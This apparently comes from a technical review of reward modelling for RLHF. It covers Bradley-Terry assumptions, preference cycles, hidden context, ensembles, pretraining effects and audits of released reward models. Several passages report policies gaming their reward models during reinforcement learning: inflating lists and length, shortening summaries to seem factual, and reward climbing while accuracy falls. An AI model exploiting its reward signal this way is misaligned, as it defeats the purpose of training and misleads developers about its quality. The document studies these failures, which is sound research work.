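*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores of the kind in the bottom row exist if and only if majority preferences are transitive. However, Bradley-Terry training may not find them. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, raters prefer A to B about 60% of the time, A to C about 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, perhaps because the flaws in C are easier to notice next to B. The majority preferences give the order A, B, C, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0.

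When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, more data doesn't remove the resulting error. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training minimises the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, weighted by how often raters see each pair. In their simulations with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the model held, and by 6.6 points when it didn't.

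### What the scores capture

Raters can meet this condition while using any number of criteria, as long as each criterion adds a fixed number of points and the totals determine the odds of preferring one response to another. Their choices can be very noisy. They can also care about different things on different prompts, because the condition applies to each prompt separately.

The way developers collect data can guarantee that the Bradley-Terry model holds. Suppose that, for each prompt, a strong language model supplies the chosen answer and a weak one independently supplies the rejected answer. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model then holds exactly, with a score equal to the log of how many times more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce the answer. A phrase that only the strong model uses would raise this score even if no reader cared about it. Pukdee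 and colleagues consider it a warning sign when someone made the chosen answer by editing the rejected one, because the two answers are then not independent.

A good fit is therefore no evidence that the raters judged well. Suppose that raters, on reflection, would favour a plain answer by 0.5 points, but that habit adds 1 point to any answer with bullet points. They choose the bulleted answer 62% of the time. The habit adds a fixed amount to each bulleted answer, so it cancels around every cycle just as quality does. Scores that include the effect of the habit therefore reproduce the choices perfectly.

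An even split is also ambiguous. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is easy to miss, such as a subtle error in a long proof. A reward model gives both kinds of pair a margin near zero.

### Disagreement pooled into one score

A reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the rater's identity. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the model's input. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families.

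Suppose that 80% of users are well off and lose 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the information then benefits users by 1.2 units on average. But each judgement counts once, however much is at stake for the person who makes it. Since 80% of the judgements favour the answer without the information, that answer scores 1.39 points higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Training does recover that order if the hidden context adds noise that is independent and identically distributed across answers, under a mild condition on the shape of the noise distribution. In the Pell Grant example, the noise is not identically distributed, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most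 other content.

What training recovers in general is the order given by the Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often, and the idea behind it is short. At the best fit, the gradient on each score is zero, so an answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins:

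Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over all answers b, and a counts as winning half the time against itself. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the right side must be larger as well. This explains the reversal described above: B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five voters. Two of them rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. The Borda rule, which counts pairwise wins, puts red first with 7, ahead of blue with 6 and green with 2. Yet three of the five voters prefer blue to either of the others. This makes blue the Condorcet winner, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines as an option that a majority prefers to every other one. The Borda rule can therefore fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. That isn't clearly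 a mistake, since no voter ranks red last and two rank blue last. But developers who train a reward model adopt the Borda rule without deliberately choosing it.

When the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, the best fit can rank one option below another even though every voter prefers the first, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Reweighting the loss can prevent this, according to later work described by Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

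Pooling can also create cycles that no individual rater has. If three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each of them is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Pooling can violate the condition even when raters don't disagree about the order. Suppose that half of them see a margin of 2 between A and B and another 2 between B and C, while the other half can't tell the answers apart. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, so the condition requires them to prefer A to C 83% of the time, but they do so only 74% of the time.

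Better features don't remove this problem. Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable part of the loss into a part caused by features too coarse to tell some answers apart and a part caused by conflicts that no score can resolve. Richer features reduce the first part but expose more of the conflicts. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the sum of the two parts was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

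Distributional reward models are the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. In one version the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the chance of preferring a to b is

Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A large s marks an answer whose value depends on something the model can't observe. A second version returns probabilities for a fixed set of possible scores.

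They tested both on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which half of the labels mark the more helpful response and the other half mark the more harmless one. The test prompts were jailbreaks, written to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher on 25% of them, compared with 52% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. The distributional models detected the mixture. In the mean-and-deviation version, differences between answers accounted for 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the separate halves.

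When the second version ranked answers by the mean of their score distribution, it failed 32% of the time, more often than the standard model. Ranking them by a very low percentile instead lowered the failure rate to 13%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66% with either ranking, two points below the standard model's. The improvement therefore came from the cautious ranking rule, which suits a case where one of the two hidden criteria is safety. In the Pell Grant example, caution could just as well favour leaving the information out.

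Pairwise data also can't reveal which groups of raters exist. If half of the raters rank three answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits 50-50. The same happens if half rank them B-A-C and the other half C-A-B, although everyone now puts A in the middle instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports more generally that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers.

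### Dependence on the other answers

The Borda count averages over an answer's rivals, so the fitted score depends on which rivals the raters saw. In the colour example, removing green changes the winner, because blue beats red three to two. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that, for language models, a reward model implicitly compares each answer with the distribution of answers it was trained on, so its scores can change when a new policy supplies those answers.

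Near copies have a similar effect. Take the 70% cycle, where all three answers score the same, and add a copy of C that does exactly as well as C against the other two. B now usually beats two of its three rivals, while A usually loses to both C and the copy. The best fit becomes 0.20 for B, 0 for C and its copy, and −0.20 for A, although no rater changed their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists these "clone effects" among the ways flaws in voting rules become flaws in trained models. They could easily arise in practice, because a language model sampled several times often returns nearly the same answer. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss that satisfies a formal standard of robustness to clones.

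None of this would happen if the cycle condition held, because scores that reproduce every probability remain the best fit whichever pairs the developers collect. If the scores change when the mix of pairs changes, that is a sign of misfit, at least when data are plentiful.

Raters' judgements may also depend on which other answers they see. InstructGPT's raters, for instance, saw several answers at once. If a sloppy third answer makes A look more thorough than it would next to B alone, the list is context hidden from the reward model, and the score averages over lists.

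### Ties and indecision

Many datasets don't let raters report a tie, so a rater who finds two answers equally good has to pick one. If many raters compared the same two answers, their picks would split evenly and the margin would settle near zero, but with a single label, the loss pushes the margin towards whichever answer the rater happened to pick. Ties made up 31% of the 57,477 votes that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* examines from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models and can report a tie.

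Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties decades ago. In Davidson's version from 1970, the probabilities that A wins, that B wins and that the rater declares a tie are in proportion to

e^r(A), e^r(B) and ν e^([r(A) + r(B)] / 2)

where ν reflects how readily raters declare ties. With ν at 1, two answers with equal scores tie a third of the time. At a margin of 2, the better answer wins 67% of the time, the worse one wins 9%, and 24% are ties. A recorded tie pulls unequal scores together, whereas a forced choice does so only if the rater picks the answer with the lower score. It doesn't fix the offset, because adding a constant to both scores multiplies all three terms by the same factor. Two excellent answers can tie, and so can two useless ones.

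Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that a forced choice can hide whether a person is indifferent or conflicted. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent, while someone deciding between their mother and a thousand strangers is torn between two strongly held priorities. Either person may answer arbitrarily, and a standard model treats the result as noise around a small difference in score. A rater choosing between a blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one may also be conflicted. A policy trained on the labels would then treat the two answers as nearly interchangeable, even though the choice matters a great deal to the rater.

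Their remedy is to let people report indecision. In simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences, even when the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. When the simulated people had to choose and settled their conflicts in ways that didn't match the learner's assumptions, accuracy fell a lot on some measures and little on others. The simulations used simple decisions with known features, so it is unclear how much of the benefit carries over to long chatbot answers.

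Flanigan and Si also describe preferences in which what a person wants on one prompt depends on how the model answers another. For example, a person may accept either a joke about one political party or a refusal to make one, as long as the model treats the other party the same way. Judgements made one prompt at a time can miss such preferences, and Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest forms can't be detected from those judgements.

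### Models without a single score

Some researchers replace the score with a network that takes both answers at once and returns the probability P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) directly, so it can represent any cycle. But a single answer then has no score that the policy can be trained to maximise. Munos and colleagues therefore turn training into a game between two policies, where each policy's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its answers to the other's. They look for the Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

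In the 70% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses 70% of the time to one that always answers C. The equilibrium, called the Nash policy, gives each answer a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any other policy. Munos and colleagues describe a population with three types of people in nearly equal numbers. A policy that maximises reward gives only one answer, and a slight shift in those numbers changes which one, while the Nash policy still gives each answer close to a third of the time.

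This variety disappears when there is a Condorcet winner. In the colour example the equilibrium is always blue, so without a KL penalty a 60% majority determines every answer. In an experiment on summaries, a language model judge preferred the best Nash policy to a standard RLHF policy 60% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiment wasn't meant to show that either method is better, since the two policies relied on different models of preference.

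Networks that read two answers together are expensive, because ranking K answers takes on the order of K² runs, and their verdicts can depend on which answer comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each answer a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers (a, b) per answer, the log odds of preferring the first answer to the second are

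a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

If b is 1 for every answer, this is a₁ − a₂, the ordinary Bradley-Terry margin. But three vectors of length 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70% cycle exactly. Vectors with more entries can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. On data built to contain cycles, Zhang and colleagues' model was almost always right, while the Bradley-Terry model did little better than guessing. Their model also did better on RewardBench, but that benchmark tests isolated pairs, so the gain may have nothing to do with cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) models the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately.

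All these models only compare an answer with a particular rival, so they can't measure how good it is on its own. Best-of-n therefore needs a rule for picking a winner from pairwise comparisons, and a quality threshold needs a reference answer. The models also avoid the problem of offsets, but only because they never put answers to different prompts on a common scale.

### How often real preferences break the condition

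The most direct test on human votes is in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, which uses 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. It excludes ties and any pair with fewer than 100 decisive votes. It measures the share of the squared log odds, weighted by how often people compared each pair, that no set of scores can reproduce. This share was 4.2%, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would rarely reach 4.2% (p = 0.008). When ties count as half a win for each side, the evidence weakens to p = 0.06.

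So the violation is probably real but small. After a correction for noise, the best single score loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, roughly a ninetieth of what it loses in the 70% cycle. A cyclic part of this size need not overturn any majority. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) points out that preferences become intransitive only when the cyclic part dominates the part that scores can represent. The test also compares whole language models, with votes pooled over prompts and voters, so it doesn't measure how often people's preferences among answers to one prompt form a cycle.

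Language models used as judges show larger violations. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found three-way cycles in judgements of long answers in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports an overall rate of 10.8% for a small Llama 3 model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the weaker test of strong stochastic transitivity to language models' own preferences, and every model failed it on every dataset (p < 0.01). No single ranking with independent, identically distributed noise can explain those choices, whatever the noise distribution. These violations matter for reward models because many developers now use language models to label their comparisons.

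There is little evidence on whether human raters' preferences contain cycles, partly because of how developers collect the data. If each prompt has only one pair of answers, the data can't show a cycle. If a rater ranks several answers, as InstructGPT's raters did, the ranking can't contain a cycle, even if the rater would have produced one by judging each pair separately. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, and takes the view that, without one, transitivity is usually a sign of a more capable judge.

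That is the best argument for keeping a single score. Many cycles may come from inattention or from answers that are nearly equal, and a model that leaves them out loses little. The evidence so far seems to me to support this as far as fit is concerned, though a low average loss could hide serious conflicts on a few prompts.

Pooled disagreement is the more serious problem, and tests of fit can't detect it. The Pell Grant example has only two answers, so it can't contain a cycle. A single score reproduces the 80-20 split exactly, and a Nash policy would also leave out the Pell Grant information. The harm comes from counting every judgement equally, regardless of how much is at stake for the person making it. A more flexible model of the same comparisons would also count them equally.

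## Training experiments: changing the pretraining and keeping the preference data

Two reward models can fit the same comparisons equally well and still score new answers differently, because the comparisons don't determine the offsets and cover only a tiny share of the answers a policy could write. If pretraining settles the rest, changing it while keeping the comparisons should change the scores. Several teams have tried such changes, from a new random seed to an extra training stage on millions of forum votes.

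### Twenty-five reward models per task

In the cleanest of these experiments, *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five runs at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times on the same labels, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

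Two of the three tasks used comparisons, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. For each group, the table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs, the standard deviation of that accuracy over the 25 models, and how often two models chose the same answer from 16 new ones.

| Task and size | Held-out accuracy | Same choice out of 16, shared pretraining | Same choice out of 16, different pretraining |
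|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant, 220M | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant, 770M | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant, 3B | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 55% | 44% |

The 25 models look interchangeable on held-out pairs, but they differ when they rank 16 fresh samples from a policy. At every size, two models with different pretraining seeds choose different top answers more than half the time, though chance agreement would be only 6%. Models with the same pretraining seed agree more often. This gap shrinks as the models grow, mostly because same-seed models agree less, but at 3 billion parameters it is still 17 percentage points on summaries and 11 on assistant replies.

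Models could choose different answers that are equally good, so we also need to compare their scores. When a 3-billion-parameter model picks the best of 64 summaries, its own score for the winner is 2.21 points above the average for a single sample. The gain is 1.96 points when measured by other models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when measured by models from different pretraining runs. Some drop is unavoidable because picking the highest score favors answers that the selecting model overrates. The further drop from 1.96 to 1.68 comes from changing the pretraining seed, because models that share a pretraining run also share some of their mistakes.

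Reinforcement learning widens the disagreement between reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt at intervals during training and measured how well pairs of reward models agreed on the ranking. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower between models with different pretraining. The policy's summaries were becoming less like those the raters had compared, and the preference labels constrain the ranking of such summaries less.

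### A penalty that fixes the offset

Before combining these models into ensembles, the team had to deal with the free offset c(x). They added a term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²

with η at 0.01. The new term has the same slope for both scores, so it moves them up or down together and leaves their margin alone. Suppose the two scores are 7 and 5. The margin is 2, and the penalty pulls the scores towards 1 and −1, where their sum is zero. A sufficiently flexible network can get there without any loss of fit, because the offset was free to begin with.

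Without such a rule, the median or minimum score over an ensemble depends on each model's arbitrary offset. Suppose three reward models score two answers, A and B. The first two models score A at 1 and B at −1, and the third does the reverse. The medians are 1 for A and −1 for B, so A wins, in line with two of the three models. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores and subtracting 10 from both of the second's doesn't affect the fit to the comparisons, but the scores become 11, −9 and −1 for A, and 9, −11 and 1 for B. The medians are now −1 and 1, so B wins. The third model now supplies both medians because its offset lies between the other two. Rankings by the minimum also depend on the offsets, but rankings by the mean don't.

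The penalty makes the ensemble members' scores comparable on a single prompt, but not across prompts. It sets zero at the midpoint between the scores of the two answers in each training pair, so it pulls a pair of excellent answers to one prompt and a pair of useless answers to another toward the same average of zero. If the network satisfied the penalty perfectly, any difference in average quality between the two prompts would disappear from its scores.

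### The task trained on ratings

For the third task, the reward model judged whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with the article. It was trained on single examples labeled for whether one text follows from another, rather than on preferences between two answers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such models have no free offset, so one can take the median or minimum of their scores without adjusting them first. Accuracy was 86.7%, 88.3% and 91.3% at the three sizes, with standard deviations of up to 1.2 points.

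Ensembles brought only small improvements here, and it made little difference whether their members had different pretrainings. We can't attribute this to the ratings, because the task differs in too many other ways. The team guesses that every reward model rewards an easy way to be factually consistent, which is to write very little. During reinforcement learning, the summaries did become shorter, and they dropped numbers that could have been wrong. So although the ratings fixed the zero of the scale, the policy still found high-scoring answers that nobody would want.

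A later experiment separates the label type from the task somewhat better. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters, once on comparisons from HelpSteer2, a human-labelled dataset, and once on the same dataset's ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The choice of starting model mattered with ratings as well as with comparisons. In both cases, the best alternatives to Meta's Llama 3, the usual choice, scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench at similar size.

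Those 40 models differ in architecture, data and earlier fine-tuning all at once, so the comparison can't say which of these matters. One part of the study is more specific. Starting from the plain Llama 3.1 8B base model gave a RewardBench score of 72.9%, and starting from a version already fine-tuned on example answers gave 84.2%. Nearly all of the difference lay outside ordinary chat, where the two scored 93.9% and 95.3%. On safety they scored 64.7% and 84.9%. The preference labels were enough to teach either network to recognise a good chat reply, while its judgement of harmful requests depended heavily on what it had learned beforehand. (Released reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma also differ in the values they favour.)

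### What ensembles fixed

If reward models from different pretrainings make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, either from five pretrainings or from five fine-tunings of one pretraining. To judge the answers the ensembles selected, they used a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data and counted how often it scored the selected answer above a sample from the starting policy.

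| 3B reward models, scores averaged | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tunings of one pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretrainings | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The different ways of combining the scores performed similarly, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. The cautious rules, such as taking the minimum, helped only slightly, and only for the smaller models on summaries.

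Reinforcement learning was a harder test of the ensembles. Using the smallest reward models on the assistant task, the team trained policies under a moderate penalty (β = 0.1) and a weak one (β = 0.025). With a single reward model, the policy's score on the larger model's scale fell from 1.43 under the moderate penalty to −0.35 under the weak one. With an ensemble of five fine-tunings it fell from 1.50 to 0.04, but with five pretrainings it fell only from 1.51 to 1.22. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored above 2.2 under the weak penalty even with a single reward model, and 2.55 with five pretrainings.

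These figures probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging. When the team instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, as the judge, they found more cases where further optimisation made the answers worse. Ensembles still beat single models, but on the assistant task the difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n was no longer significant.

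### Errors that every member shared

The ensemble of five pretrainings did not prevent some failures. In the assistant data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the replies, both with the ensemble and with three of its members used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original. Raters had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and the policy exaggerated both traits far beyond anything in the data.

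The lists are the more informative case because the labels show no obvious preference for them, but networks from different random seeds still extended the ordering in the same direction. These networks shared an architecture, a pretraining objective and a corpus, so the disagreement in the first table is a lower bound on how much pretraining can matter.

The arithmetic of averaging explains why adding members helps so little against this. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J reward models whose errors each have variance s² and an average correlation of ρ. The error of their mean score has variance

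s² [1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J]

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average score is 0.6 s², about the same as for 1.7 independent models. Even a thousand models would not bring it below 0.5 s². *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more optimistic result under a stricter condition. It shows that if the members of an ensemble are unbiased, policies trained on the ensemble approach the best possible result at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of members. Reward models that all favor lists do not meet this condition, because they share a bias.

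A developer also cannot find a shared error by looking at the scores, as Afrin and Shihab show in a short proof. Suppose every member of the ensemble scores lists one point too high. The scores would be the same if lists really were one point better and the members scored them correctly. The members agree in both cases, so a developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell which is true.

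Even combining networks from different developers may not prevent a policy from earning more reward as its answers get worse. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families judged solutions to school maths problems, and the policy's reward was their average log probability of answering "Yes". Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the reward kept climbing. The result applies only loosely to reward models trained on comparisons, because the judges were prompted language models and one of them was the policy itself.

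### Forum votes before human labels

A developer can also change the starting network by training it on many cheap preferences before the expensive ones. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced this stage at Anthropic in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) and called it preference model pretraining. They took millions of pairs from the web: Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments ranked by votes, and Wikipedia passages before and after someone reverted vandalism. They trained language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these pairs, then on small datasets about summaries, common sense and ethics.

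The extra stage helped most when labels were scarce. With 500 labelled pairs, accuracy improved considerably for models above roughly a billion parameters and hardly at all for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still improved, but less. The web data often had little in common with the final task, so the models must have learned something fairly general from it.

The team turned each comparison in which A had beaten B into two new pairs: A labelled "good" should beat A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" should beat B labelled "good". Pretraining on these pairs gave higher accuracy than pretraining on the ordinary comparisons, by 5 points with 500 final training pairs and by 2 points with 5,000. The team thinks this is because a full ranking teaches the network a detailed order that later training has to undo.

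One experiment tested the explanation on 676 meaningless symbols with an arbitrary ranking. A network first learned a scrambled version of the ranking and then the true one. The more scrambled the first version was, the more examples the network needed to learn the second, and beyond some point it would have done better without pretraining. Pretraining on a split into a good half and a bad half worked about as well as pretraining on a moderately scrambled ranking. An ordering learned earlier therefore persists into later training, whether or not it matches the new labels.

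Both sides of each new pair contain the same text, so anything that depends only on the text cancels, and the margin between "good" and "bad" rates a single answer. The margin is zero when that answer is equally likely to have won or lost its original pair. This zero still depends on the answer it was compared with, since a mediocre answer that beat a terrible one counts as good. The fine-tuning that followed used ordinary comparisons, which leave the offset free again.

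The stage gave a consistent improvement only when it combined the preference loss with further language modelling on the winning texts. With the preference loss alone, it helped when there were very few final labels but hurt when there were more. Language modelling alone did about as well as skipping the stage, so the benefit doesn't come simply from training on more text. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss by itself favours trivial features such as length. They also tried an ensemble of two summary models, one prepared on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, which improved accuracy by only about half a point.

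### Fifteen million pairs

Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the idea at a much larger scale. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers to the same question, ordered by votes, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them in a single pass. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on tests of three kinds:

- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer is well written but contains an error or misses the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at every size.
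- On tests with a correct answer, such as maths and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest improved on none.
- On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling or began to rise, at every size.

Style is part of the trouble with subjective tests. Early in training, the models were right about 82% of the validation pairs in which the longer answer had won, and 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed level while the second rose. The models evidently learned to favor longer answers first, and it took millions of pairs to weaken that preference. Votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4 favor length and formatting, so a reward model that relies less on those features can look worse on tests that use these judgments. Correcting for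 style explains why the largest model seemed no better than the middle one, but not why more data didn't help.

The team then fine-tuned reward models on three human preference datasets, with and without the forum stage. The table shows accuracy, corrected for style, for the 72-billion-parameter model without the stage and then with it.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
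| Correct code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Correct maths | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The stage helps most when there are few human labels and answers are objectively right or wrong. It helps a little with human votes and doesn't help with harmlessness overall. In reinforcement learning with the team's own labels, it raised scores on an internal coding test from 56.6 to 64.5 and on creative writing from 73.5 to 78.1.

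Wang and colleagues acknowledge that more forum data helped least with subjective qualities, which are where reward models matter most now that developers can check maths and code with programs. For these qualities, they expect better annotation to help more than scale.

### Web text in place of labels

*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops preference labels altogether. Its method, reward-based scaling, splits passages of mathematical web text in two. The first 512 tokens serve as the prompt and the next 1,024 as the preferred answer. The rejected answers are the continuations of the other passages in the batch, usually 31. The training set has 11 million tokens, or roughly 7,000 passages.

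The result of Pukdee and colleagues on how the Bradley-Terry model can hold exactly shows what such training aims at. If the rejected text is an independent draw from the corpus, the ideal score is

r(x, y) = log [P(y follows x) / P(y appears anywhere)] + c(x)

This measures how well a text fits its prompt, so it rewards quality only to the extent that good answers fit better than bad ones. In practice the draws weren't independent, because many rejected continuations came from the same document as the prompt. That made the task harder and seems to have been essential. When the team cut passages only at the ends of sentences, which broke up the runs of passages from the same document, the gain on RewardBench 2 shrank from 7.7 points to 0.8.

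*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model four answers to most prompts, only one of them right, so guessing scores 25%. Llama 3.2 3B with a random output layer scored about 26% on this benchmark, averaged over five seeds. After training on web text it reached 36.2%, with gains of 16 points on maths and 5 on safety. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of the same size trained on curated preferences, scored 74.7%. The best web-trained model reached 57.0%, but it started from a version of Qwen2.5 7B that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions.

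Fan and colleagues also used that model as the reward for training a small Llama model on maths problems. The Llama model's accuracy on one test rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, about level with the 41.9% and 43.9% it reached with two Skywork models as the reward. But the same Qwen network with a random, untrained output layer raised accuracy to 39.9%, so most of the improvement needed no preference training. A policy's success is therefore weak evidence about what its reward model has learned. The reported figures are also the best of five passes through the data, which inflates them all.

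The study uses a variant of the centring penalty that squares each score separately. Since

r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)² = ½ [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]² + ½ [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]²

it restrains the margin as well as the offset, and so helps set the unit. At the strength the team chose, 0.01, the earlier calculation for a penalty on a single pair gives a margin of about 3.4. They observed margins of around 4.

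Best-of-n on school maths problems improved by more than 5 points with the penalty and by 2.8 points without it. Without the penalty, results also got worse as n grew, eventually falling below those from choosing an answer at random. Changing the offset or unit of the scores doesn't affect which answer best-of-n picks, so the penalty must have changed which answers scored highest, perhaps by discouraging a few extreme scores, as the team suggests.

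### Two different gaps in the data

Fan and colleagues hope that centring also makes scores comparable across prompts, but none of these experiments could show whether it does. Held-out accuracy and best-of-n only compare answers to the same prompt. The larger T5 judge compared policies on the same prompts, and the reinforcement learning runs with web-trained and forum-trained reward models normalised scores within each prompt.

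The experiments do establish that pretraining determines how a reward model extends its ordering beyond the pairs that raters labelled. This matters in practice because RLHF can go significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model lineages, as Malik and colleagues found. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model will be useful for a given policy.

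More comparisons can resolve an uncertain ordering, but they can't give the scores a zero point. If a developer worries about how the model scores lists, for example, raters can compare lists with plain paragraphs on a few thousand prompts. Those comparisons will determine the margin between the two, whatever the network learned in pretraining.

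## Audits of released models: traces of the base model

Changing the random seed of pretraining changes which answers a reward model ranks highest, but not in a direction a developer could predict. Choosing a different family of base model might have a more consistent effect. Many leading open reward models start from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. If each family has its own effect, the reward models built on it should share preferences that nobody asked the raters about. Researchers have looked for such effects by comparing released models' scores on the same answers and by decomposing the hidden vectors that produce the scores.

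### Every token as an answer

In exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to one question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Sorting them by score ranks every possible one-token answer without sampling from a policy. All the answers share a prompt, so the free offset c(x) doesn't affect the ranking.

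The team, based mostly at Oxford, ran the search on ten open reward models. Nine came from the top twenty on RewardBench, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3.

One developer trained two of the ten models on the same preference data, one from Gemma 2 2B and the other from Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma-based model gives its highest score, 4.59, to "LOVE", and scores other spellings of "love" almost as high, along with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model gives its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom", and also scores "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" highly. "LOVE" still comes fourth in the Llama-based model, at 3.25, behind three spellings of "freedom", which makes the contrast a little less sharp. If differences in score are read as log odds, the margin of 0.11 means that a rater would choose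 "freedom" over "LOVE" 53% of the time.

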